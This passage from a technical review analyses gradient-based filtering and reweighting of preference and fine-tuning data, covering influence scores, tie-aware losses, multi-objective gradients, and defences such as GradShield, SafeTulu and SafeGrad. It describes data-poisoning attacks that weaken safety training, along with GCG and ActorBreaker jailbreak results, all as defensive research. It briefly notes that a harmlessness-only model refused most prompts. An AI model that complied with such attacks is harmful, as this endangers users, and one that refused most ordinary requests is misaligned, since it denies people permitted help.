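The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Deleting one example has little effect in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the parameters in place, but it can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose $v = (1, 1)$ and $g_i = (3, -2)$. The plain inner product is $+1$, so the example looks helpful. If the loss has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the classical score is $0.3 - 2 = -1.7$, and the example looks harmful. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, as most filters for language models do, can therefore change the sign of an example's score.

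### When the target needs the examples that oppose it

The ten-vote example shows how a correct score can still lead to a bad deletion. Suppose the target is a validation set with the same 70–30 split between answers A and B. The slope of the average validation loss is $\sigma(m) - 0.7$, which is $-0.2$ at a margin of zero. Each vote for B has a gradient of $+0.5$ there and an influence score of $-0.1$, so all three votes for B oppose the target. But if the developer deletes them, training on the seven remaining votes, all for A, drives the margin towards infinity, and the validation loss grows without limit.

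The score was accurate for the first step, but the sign changes at a margin of 0.85. At a margin of 2, after training has overshot, the validation slope is $+0.18$ and each vote for B scores about $+0.16$. A filter that measured influence only at the start would miss this change.

Adding up influence scores can also mislead. At the best margin, the validation gradient is zero, so every vote has a score of zero. Yet deleting one vote for B and retraining raises the validation loss from 0.611 to 0.627. Deleting two raises it to 0.717, and deleting all three makes it infinite. Each score estimates the effect of deleting one example while keeping the others, but a filter deletes many at once.

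The verdicts also depend on who is in the validation set. If it contained only people who prefer A, the votes for B would score negative at every margin, and vice versa.

### Pairs of medium influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who wrote out the influence score for DPO, tested whether higher-scoring pairs make better training data. They took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and trained Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B with DPO for five epochs. After each epoch, they scored every training pair against the average validation gradient and split the pairs into thirds. They then continued training from that checkpoint on each third separately.

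Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. The middle third worked best, and its test loss fell steadily. On the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. This can happen when training widens a few margins and shrinks many others. If four pairs each have $\beta m = 1$, their average loss is 0.31. If one rises to 9 and the other three drop to 0, the average $\beta m$ rises from 1 to 2.25, but the average loss also rises, to 0.52.

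They therefore proposed the truncated influence function, which keeps pairs with medium scores and discards both ends. The one-step rule doesn't predict this, because it implies that the pairs most aligned with the target should help most. They argue that imperfect validation labels make extreme scores unreliable, and show that the resulting error in a score grows with the length of the example's gradient. But noise alone would normally leave the top third somewhat better than the middle third. Gradient length may matter more directly. The score is an inner product rather than a cosine, so pairs with long gradients tend to land at the two ends, and training on them changes the model more at the same learning rate. Ranking the pairs by cosine would help separate the two explanations.

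Exact scores are also slow to compute, taking about ten hours on one H100 GPU for 5,000 pairs and the 1-billion-parameter model. A faster rule, LossDiff-IRM, took five minutes. It trains a second model on the validation set and subtracts that model's loss on each pair from the current model's loss. If the second model is one gradient step away from the current model, this difference is approximately $\eta\, g_i \cdot v$. The rule keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both this difference and the current margin, which also correlates with influence early in training.

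The researchers tested the rule that takes less compute on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using two preference losses and four benchmarks. On average, the win rate against the starting model was about 66% with all the data and 75% with the selected pairs, which made up 50–64% of the data. The headline gain of 13.58% in win rate is relative. A random subset of the same size gave 65%, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the gain. Filters based on GPT-4's scores or a reward model did better than the random subset but worse than the new rule. With DPO, the new rule's relative lead over the next-best method was 4–10%.

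The discarded pairs were less useful, but few of the results suggest they did harm. When the researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on those pairs alone, the trained models still beat their starting versions in 11 of 12 comparisons.

This evidence is also less informative about targets than it seems. The validation set was a fifth of the same UltraFeedback data, so until the model starts to memorise its training pairs, the average validation gradient should be close to the average training gradient. The target is then much like ConGrad's consensus direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested noisy validation labels by reversing 10–40% of them, and in many cases the selected data still beat the full data. But random reversals mostly shorten the average validation gradient. At the start of training, reversing 40% of the labels on average leaves the gradient's direction unchanged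 and cuts its length to a fifth. Random reversals therefore don't test the effect of using a validation set from people with different preferences, which could change the gradient's direction.

They also found that different models selected different pairs, with more overlap between models of the same family. This supports their view that a pair's value depends on the model, but it doesn't show how much a model loses by training on another model's selection.

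### GradShield and planted harmful examples

Safety filters use a target that is clearly separate from the training data. The two main filters work on supervised fine-tuning data, where each example is a prompt with a single response, so their results apply to preference pairs only by analogy.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on data from customers, some of which may weaken the model's safety training. Unlike SafeGrad, which projects away the conflicting part of a gradient, GradShield removes whole examples. It needs a measure of safety with a gradient, so it gives the model a harmful request and compares two possible first words of the reply:

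$$S = \text{logit}(\text{“I”}) - \text{logit}(\text{“Sure”}).$$

A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts scores into probabilities. "I" usually begins a refusal, and "Sure" usually begins a compliant answer. An example's harmfulness score is the inner product of its training gradient (after any rescaling by the optimizer) and the gradient of $S$. Training moves the model's parameters against the example's gradient, so a positive score means that training on the example lowers safety.

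Hu and colleagues derive this from the leave-one-out effect, which is how much final safety changes when the example is left out of training. The effect equals $\eta$ times the average inner product over training, plus an error of order $n\eta^2$ for $n$ steps. The error comes from the example's influence on all later updates, so it grows with $n$. In practice, they compute the score once, on the initial model, using a single harmful request.

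The company first fine-tunes on all the customer's data and releases the model if it passes a safety test. If the model fails, GradShield scores every example and removes those above a threshold. To set the threshold, it fits both a single bell curve and a mixture of two bell curves to the scores. If the mixture fits much better, GradShield places the threshold between the mixture's two groups. Otherwise it places the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, which would remove about 2% of the examples if the scores followed a bell curve. The company then fine-tunes again from the original model. It lowers the threshold if the new model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has become too poor at the customer's task.

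In the main test, the researchers mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model complied with 98% of harmful requests without a defence and 1% with GradShield, while its summaries were equally good. Llama Guard, a filter that classifies examples by their content, reduced compliance to 7%. The gradient score was more useful against "identity-shift" examples, which contain no openly harmful text. These examples raised compliance to 75%, which Llama Guard reduced only to 53% and GradShield to 1%. Keeping all the data and adding 100 examples of safe behaviour also reduced compliance to 8% here, but barely helped against the openly harmful examples.

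Hu and colleagues did not compare GradShield with random removal. This matters less than usual, because removing a modest random share would leave most of the planted examples in place. More importantly, they don't report how many harmless examples the filter removed, although they knew which examples they had planted. Stable summary quality doesn't show that the filter removed few of them, since a model might learn the task just as well from far fewer than 1,000 summaries. They also measured refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, and a target that rewards opening with "I" over "Sure" could plausibly increase both.

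The score was consistent across harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.92 between scores computed from one request and the average from nine others. However, this check pooled ordinary datasets with harmful ones, and the large difference between them would raise the correlation, so agreement among ordinary examples alone could be lower. The score also depends on the model that computes it. When Hu and colleagues used a model that had already been trained on harmful data, the filter stopped separating harmful examples from harmless ones.

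### SafeTulu and ordinary data

Ordinary instruction data can also weaken safety, even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the responsible examples in Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 prompts and responses. Their target was a set of 43,469 unsafe responses. They computed gradients for the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, compressed them, grouped the target gradients into clusters, and compared each training example's gradient with its nearest cluster. Training on an example with high similarity also makes the unsafe responses more likely. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest similarity to produce SafeTulu.

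The table shows how often an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded against models trained on each version. The attack adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
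| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The reported reduction of "up to 22%" is Qwen's relative drop, equal to 10.7 percentage points. Random removal doesn't explain that drop, but it accounted for about 2 points of the 4.7-point drop in the larger Llama model. SafeTulu also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns, but by only 3 to 7 points compared with the full data.

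General ability changed little. The tests are weak evidence for the two smallest models, which scored close to guessing on medical questions regardless of their training data. The 8-billion-parameter model provides better evidence and showed no clear loss on mathematics, coding, medicine or general knowledge. Compared with random removal, SafeTulu made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests, by about 3 to 5 points. Only the gap for Llama 3.2 1B is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

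Reddy and colleagues then compared the removed examples with those that stayed. Among mathematics problems solved with code, the filter more often removed solutions in which the code failed, for instance when a software library was missing, and the model noticed the error and carried on. It also tended to remove word problems that carry quantities through a story one operation at a time, and to keep problems with explicit algebra. The researchers suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of compliance, but call these patterns "suggestive rather than established".

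The filter removed 7.9% of that mathematics subset. Examples with code errors were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as the subset's average example, so about 13% of them were removed, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. Most tool failures therefore stayed in SafeTulu, and no experiment tested whether they reduce safety. A model that uses tools needs to learn how to recover from errors, and none of the reported benchmarks measures that skill separately.

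The filter also removed examples meant to make models safer. It deleted 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two safety subsets of the training data, which is about twice the overall rate. One deleted example was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. This probably happened because a refusal and an unsafe answer to similar requests share a subject, which makes their gradients more alike. Subtracting the gradient of safe responses to the same prompts should remove some of this similarity. An earlier filter by He, Xia and Henderson does this, but it reduced attacks less than SafeTulu did in these tests.

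The loss of safety examples may explain why removing more data stopped helping. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell from 38% to 30% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39%. If each example had a fixed effect that the score measured correctly, removing the next most harmful 20% should not have raised the success rate again.

Reddy and colleagues tried no other target set for SafeTulu, but a separate experiment in the paper shows how much the target can matter. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They tested whether the gradients of insecure code examples are closer to the gradients of those harmful responses than the gradients of matched secure examples are. With a Mistral model already trained on insecure code, the insecure example scored higher in 86.5% of random comparisons, where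 chance would give 50%. For a similar Qwen model, the figure was 60.4%. When they replaced Qwen's own harmful responses with Mistral's, the figure fell to 24.7%, meaning the secure example usually scored higher.

Using the models from before the insecure-code training gave 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. A filter has to choose before training, so the strong signal appeared too late to be useful. SafeTulu's own scores worked better in this respect, since they came from a small model without such training and improved models from other families.

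Some filters that don't use gradients work better than gradient filters. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores examples by how far they shift the model's internal activations towards compliance. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 62% of one set of harmful requests. Removing 20% of the examples lowered this to 58% and 52% with two gradient filters, and to 40% and 33% with two activation-based filters. The 33% came from the paper's own method, and the comparison had no control that removed a random 20%.

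He, Xia and Henderson did use a random control when training on only 1,000 examples. Training on the 1,000 examples that their method rated safest in another dataset, Dolly, led to harmful answers 31.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for random examples. A score can therefore identify many of the worst examples without reliably identifying the safe ones.

### Protecting general ability

Preference training often makes a model worse at other tasks, an effect called the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with a filter called BALIGN, described in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They justify the filter by analysing the DPO gradient, but the filter itself does not measure gradients. It penalises a preference pair if the starting model strongly favours one response (more heavily if it favours the chosen one),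 if the responses differ in length, or if the pair's wording resembles that of general ability tests. It keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total penalty.

To test these features separately, the researchers divided the HH-RLHF dataset into fifths by each feature and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth. Average performance on five general tests fell by 0.08 points after training on the pairs about which the starting model was most neutral, and by 3.48 points after training on those about which it was least neutral. The length gap had a similar but weaker effect. The fifth with the most similar wording caused slightly less forgetting than the fifth with the least, 0.85 points against 0.95, although Kim and colleagues' gradient argument predicts more, because texts with similar vocabulary should update the same parameters and so interfere. The most similar fifth also improved preference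 accuracy less, by 1.67 points against 3.80, which is a reason to avoid such pairs but not evidence that they damage other abilities.

The full comparison includes a real gradient filter, Orthogonal Gradient Selection (OGS), from Zhang, Tian and colleagues. OGS prioritizes examples whose gradients are perpendicular to a general-knowledge gradient. Each cell gives points lost on general tests, then points gained in preference accuracy.

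| Pairs kept | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| OGS, 5% | 1.07 / 2.09 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
| Selective DPO, 5% | 5.18 / 5.64 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
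| BALIGN, 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided 51–80% of the forgetting, probably because it involves a twentieth as many updates. The choice of pairs still matters, since the 5% chosen by Selective DPO caused about as much forgetting as the full data, or more. OGS caused less forgetting than random selection in two settings and more in the other two, and the model learned less about preferences in three of the four. The test was not quite fair to OGS, because Kim and colleagues computed its scores from the chosen responses alone, as in supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the DPO gradient.

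BALIGN did better than random selection on both forgetting and preference accuracy in every setting. Its advantage in forgetting ranges from 0.15 to 1.23 points. The smallest gap is weak evidence because one of the five tests has only 164 problems, so a single problem on it changes the average by 0.12 points. The advantage in preference accuracy, 1.5 to 4.9 points, is more convincing. Much of BALIGN's benefit may therefore come from choosing pairs that are efficient for learning preferences.

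The length penalty removes both kinds of pair from the earlier example about long and short answers. This does not necessarily teach the model to favour length, because pairs of equal length leave a linear model's weight on length unchanged. But if the starting model already favours long answers, the remaining pairs can't correct it. The general tests might not reveal this bias. They cover knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics, and Kim and colleagues tuned the filter on held-out questions from the same five benchmarks, so performance on other abilities did not affect which pairs stayed.

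## Experiments that keep conflicting data and change the training

Developers can keep conflicting data, instead of deleting it, and change what the model learns from it. They can tell the model the belief behind each preference, give ties their own label, or alter the training update when objectives conflict. Few experiments on these methods include a filtered dataset for comparison, but those on ties do, and they show some of what is lost when data is removed.

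### Conditioning preferences on beliefs

Yao and colleagues, whose DPO models ended up with negative and worsening margins on minority opinions, proposed Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO). The model first states a belief $b$, such as "somewhat good job", and then writes a response that expresses it. The probability of a response is therefore

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\; p(y \mid b, x).$$

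Training has one term for each factor. A calibration term moves $p(b \mid x)$ towards the share of people who hold each belief. A DPO term compares responses after the model has stated a belief, so a critical response is preferred after a critical belief and a favourable one after a favourable belief. The two labels no longer conflict because they follow different text. In the ten-vote example, the model would learn to state one belief 70% of the time and follow it with answer A, and to state the other 30% of the time and follow it with answer B.

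The main data came from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions about global issues. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each possible answer. For the United States, 469 questions produced about 14,000 training pairs in a small version of the dataset and 177,000 in a large one. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's stated beliefs and the survey results, where 0 is a perfect match.

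| Model and country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO moved every model further from the survey and GDPO moved every model closer. GDPO raised the margins for minority opinions as well as majority ones.

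DPO would have skewed the models even if it had fit the data perfectly, though Yao and colleagues attribute its results to cancellation. In their dataset, the chosen opinion is sampled according to the survey shares $p_b$, and the rejected opinion is random. If the rejected opinion is equally likely to be any of the others, opinion $i$ beats opinion $j$ in a share $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of their comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly with rewards $r_b = \log p_b$. With these rewards, a starting model that already matches the survey would end up with probabilities proportional to $p_b^{\,1+1/\beta}$.

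One survey question was about the European Union's response to climate change, which 56% of people called somewhat good and 8% called very bad. At $\beta = 1$, a perfect fit turns these shares into 81% and less than 2%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the majority opinion gets more than 99.9%. DPO therefore exaggerates the majority's share even when every vote is counted correctly, and deleting minority votes would exaggerate it further.

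The calibration term accounts for most of GDPO's improvement on this measure. Training with it alone greatly narrowed the gap to the survey, while training with only the belief-conditioned DPO term did not. The minority labels were useful mainly as a record of how many people held each opinion, information that a filter destroys. The full method's responses also matched the stated belief better. For Pythia on the American data, GPT-4o judged the response consistent with the belief 58% of the time under GDPO, compared with 47% under both DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

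A second experiment used Amazon film reviews, with the star rating as the belief, and GDPO again came closest to the real distribution. Both datasets include explicit beliefs, which most preference datasets lack. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring missing beliefs from the text, but an error in that step would attach a preference to the wrong belief. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group of people, and the experiments did not compare it with DPO on filtered data.

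### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 examples of disagreement from each of two preference datasets and sorted them by cause. Annotators often wanted different amounts of detail or different formats. Some responses suited users with different backgrounds or goals, and some requests were matters of personal taste. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request and which of two refusals was better.

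Given these causes, the filters described earlier can remove useful preferences. Razin and colleagues removed comparisons between two refusals, but a developer who cares how a model refuses would need those comparisons. A filter that penalises large differences in length removes many of the comparisons that show how much detail people want.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects an annotator's judgement but is missing from the model's input. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which hides whether people agree about the response. The paper's method instead estimates a distribution of scores for each response.

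For example, suppose half of the annotators value a blunt answer at $+3$ and the other half value it at $-3$, while everyone values a bland answer at 0. Both answers average 0, and a vote between them would split evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. A developer who had the distribution of scores and wanted to avoid badly disappointing anyone could choose the bland answer, because its worst score is higher. A cancellation filter deletes the votes whether annotators disagree or are indifferent, and so removes part of the evidence for telling the two cases apart.

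An even split between two answers isn't enough to estimate the spread of scores, so the estimate also has to use comparisons with other responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* doesn't establish when its method recovers the true distribution. Recording each annotator's identity or reasons would be more direct, but it makes data collection harder.

### Giving ties their own label

Developers often discard pairs of responses that are about equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. The developers of Llama 3 kept only pairs in which one response was clearly better, and the developers of Qwen2 paired the response that a reward model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest.

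Chen and colleagues wanted to keep the ties, so they replaced the Bradley–Terry model with one that allows for them. Rao and Kupper proposed this model in 1967, reasoning that a judge declares a tie when the difference in quality is too small to notice. With a threshold $\alpha$, the probabilities are

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\beta m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(\beta m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-\beta m - \alpha).$$

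Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \ln 3$, so equally good responses tie half of the time. At $\beta m = 2$, A wins 71% of the time, B wins 4%, and the rest are ties.

The probability of a tie is a constant times the product of the probabilities that A wins and that B wins. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the loss on a tie equals the loss on one win for A plus the loss on one win for B, apart from a constant. A tie therefore has the same gradient as two opposing votes and limits the margin in the same way.

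Ordinary DPO can't represent a tie, so when two responses have nearly equal scores, the one with the slightly higher score becomes the winner. At the start of training, that pair has the same weight as one with a large difference in quality.

To test this on translation, the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOMZ to generate 32 translations of each sentence, then scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English. They also trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, treating about 14,000 pairs with small DPO margins as ties.

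Adding ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the starting model. This supports deleting ties if the loss cannot represent them. With the Rao–Kupper loss, however, the models performed as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the starting model. A second tie-aware loss, based on Davidson's 1970 model, gave similar results.

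The next table shows how well three translation models separated clear pairs from ties on new data, using the Rao–Kupper rule with $\beta = 0.1$. The last column gives the standard deviation of $\beta m$ on tied pairs.

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Ties classified correctly | Spread of $\beta m$ on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
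| Rao–Kupper loss, ties added | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The top row shows the effect of filtering out ties. The filtered model's $\beta m$ on tied pairs averaged only 0.7, but the large spread means the model usually had a very strong preference for one of two nearly equal translations. The tie-aware model learned to treat such translations as similar. It was less accurate on clear pairs because it classified more of them as ties.

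This is one of the few direct comparisons between deleting data and keeping it with a different loss. It favours keeping the ties if a developer wants calibrated preferences or less drift, but not if the only goal is the best BLEURT score. The experiment used BLEURT both to select the translation data and to grade the results, so human judges might find a different trade-off. The result also covers responses of similar quality, not answers people disagree about. A tie label pulls the margin to zero, whereas a vote of seven to three should leave it at 0.85.

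### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness

When labels conflict because they measure different qualities, a developer can turn each quality into a separate objective and combine the gradients. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts multiple-gradient descent to do this in reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness.

Multiple-gradient descent improves both objectives by the same amount to first order, even when one has much further to go. The new method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length or by the square of its length. For the earlier example's task gradients, $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, multiple-gradient descent changes both losses by about $-0.62t$ for a small step of size $t$. If GAPO scales both gradients to length 1, it gives them equal weight, and the losses change by about $-0.59t$ and $-0.21t$. Both objectives still improve,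 but the one with the longer gradient improves more.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, using one reward model for each quality. The scores below come from the same reward models, and higher is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
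| Adaptively weighted rewards | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, gradients scaled to length 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training for only one objective made the model much worse on the other, and the model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO did better than the adaptive weighting on both scores. Multiple-gradient descent without GAPO's gradient scaling did not clearly beat the weighting, so GAPO's advantage may come mostly from the scaling rather than from finding a direction that helps both objectives.

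A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user weight each objective. It uses a weighted sum of the length-1 gradients instead of looking for a direction that helps both objectives. In the example, a step with 80% of the weight on the first task would raise the second task's loss by about $0.52t$. P-GAPO is therefore closer to scalarization than to gradient surgery. It beat ordinary weighted rewards when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, but was slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

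Using the same reward models for training and testing favours methods that exploit those models' mistakes. GPT-4o also rated GAPO well on both qualities, but on only 129 ordinary prompts and 83 harmful ones. To save memory, GAPO uses only the last layer's gradients, which may conflict more or less than the full gradients. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether filtering the reward models' preference data would have worked equally well.

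### Conflicting labels on the same summaries

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, worked directly with 92,858 preference pairs of Reddit summaries and gave each pair two labels. One label recorded which summary people preferred for quality, and the other marked the shorter summary as the winner. The two labels conflicted in 60% of the pairs, so a filter that removed every conflict would have deleted most of the dataset.

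Their method, RACO, builds on CAGrad, which adjusts the average gradient to help the objective that would gain least. RACO replaces the average with a gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, where the user chooses the weights $w_i$. It computes correction weights $p_i$ in the same way as CAGrad, then limits each one to the user's weight. The update direction is

$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\,g_i,$$

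where $c$ is below 1 and controls the size of the correction. Without the limit, CAGrad put a large correction weight on the less important objective and moved too far from the balance the user had requested.

If RACO converges, it converges to a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.8 and the two labels on a single pair disagree. The weighted loss is lowest at $\beta m = \ln 4$, or about 1.39 in favour of the higher-quality summary, and RACO moves towards the same value. It can do better than scalarization only by reaching a better stationary point or by approaching one faster.

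The experiments compared RACO with a weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that combines losses. When one objective had much more weight, the two baselines generally improved it but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. The experiments measured performance by averaging $\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l))$ over 2,000 held-out pairs for each kind of label.

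On a pair whose labels disagree, these two scores sum to 1, because swapping the winner and loser turns $\sigma(z)$ into $\sigma(-z)$. Raising one score lowers the other by the same amount, so both averages can rise only if the model improves on pairs whose labels agree. A filter that kept only those pairs might raise both scores too, but the experiments did not include one. Such a filter would also remove the information needed to trade quality against length, because each remaining pair would have the same label for both objectives.

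Tests on newly written responses give better evidence. RACO struck a better balance between summary quality and faithfulness to the original post, especially with unequal weights. On safety data, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won all eight comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, with win rates from 53% to 77%, but narrowly lost several at lower weights. Based on the percentages, each comparison probably used about 166 judgements, which gives a standard error of about 4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

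RACO needs a separate gradient for each objective, and the researchers tuned $c$ for different model families. In the image and translation benchmarks described earlier, similar advantages over scalarization disappeared once researchers tuned the baselines equally well. RACO's results are promising evidence that a better update can use data with many conflicts, but they still need to be checked against baselines tuned with the same care.

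### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

Gradient surgery is easier to justify when one objective clearly has priority. Like GradShield, *SafeGrad* addresses harmful examples in customers' fine-tuning data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume the company also has a small set of trusted safety examples. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient for the customer's data and another for safety. If they conflict, it projects away the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the two. Unlike PCGrad, it never changes the safety gradient.

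The measured conflict was small. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.02 when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, $-0.05$ when 25% of the examples were harmful, and $-0.16$ when all of them were. These results support the idea that harmful data opposes safety, but the projection changes the customer's gradient very little. At a cosine of $-0.05$, it removes a component only 5% as long as that gradient.

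In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to classify the sentiment of sentences, with harmful examples making up 5–25% of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 49.4% of the model's responses to harmful prompts were unsafe on average. Mixing 100 safety examples into the data reduced this to 22.8%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.0%. Accuracy on sentiment classification was 93.7% with SafeGrad, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

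Part of the gain came from a better safety loss. SafeGrad trains the model to match the full output probabilities of the original safe model, rather than only to repeat refusals. With 20% harmful data, 4.4% of responses were unsafe with this loss and 11.7% with the ordinary one. Mixing safety examples into the training data left 32.7% unsafe. SafeGrad also uses a whole batch of safety examples at every step, whereas mixing makes them about one in eleven of the training examples. The main comparisons don't include a plain weighted sum with the same safety loss and batches, so they don't show how much projection itself helps.

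Simply adding the two losses might often be enough. At a cosine of $-0.05$ and with equal weights, a small step lowers the safety loss unless the safety gradient is less than 5% as long as the customer's. The safety gradient could be that short early in training, because the model starts out identical to the safe model, where the gradient of the matching loss is zero.

The full method used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory, the version with the ordinary safety loss used 14.4, and ordinary fine-tuning used 7.3. None of the baselines filtered the data, even though the harmful examples here contained nothing the company wanted the model to learn. Deleting them would be simpler if the company could find them reliably. GradShield, which tries to delete such examples, also achieved very low rates of harmful compliance, but on a different test. Mistaking a harmless example for a harmful one does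 less damage with projection than with deletion, because the model still learns from the rest of the example's gradient.

### Keeping the correct parts of a rejected response

A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain several correct steps before its mistake, and DPO lowers the probability of those steps too. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the useful steps by changing the weight of each token in the rejected response.

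Their method compares each rejected token's log-probability gradient with two others, one from the chosen response in the same pair and one averaged over all chosen responses. It takes the larger of the two inner products as the token's score $s_t$ and sets the weight to

$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right).$$

A high score means that lowering the token's probability would also make good responses less likely, so the token gets a lower weight. This weighting targets the overlap between the two responses in a pair, which can make DPO reduce the chosen response's probability. The fraction lies between $-1$ and 1, which keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The method therefore weakens the push against the whole rejected response and also shifts it from some tokens to others. Random or uniform weights with the same average performed worse, so the choice of tokens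 matters.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. Across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and knowledge, the average score was 39.86 before preference training, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 after GAW-PO. On eight benchmarks, GAW-PO had the best score of any method tested. Two benchmarks, one for reasoning and one for coding, accounted for nearly three-quarters of its average lead over DPO. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.76, below both DPO's 33.26 and the starting model's 31.47.

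GAW-PO's advantage over DPO was larger when the researchers allowed more drift from the starting model. At $\beta = 0.002$, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.82, which was higher than DPO's best result at any setting. The same pairs were useful with different token weights, so a developer who saw only DPO's failure at low $\beta$ could wrongly blame the data.

A single average of the chosen gradients could hide different kinds of good behaviour, so the researchers also grouped the gradients into clusters and protected any rejected token whose gradient agreed with at least one cluster's average. Four clusters raised the score from 47.82 to 47.94 and eight gave 47.89, but two lowered it to 46.60. The gains are too small and irregular to show that several averages are better than one. The clusters also came from the chosen responses alone, so they would not protect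 a view that the labels consistently reject.

Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though one set of weights can be reused for many runs. The baselines included other preference losses and token-weighting methods, but no filter that removes similar pairs. It is unclear whether the harm these pairs cause after reweighting would justify removing some of them.

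### Objectives that interfere without conflicting gradients

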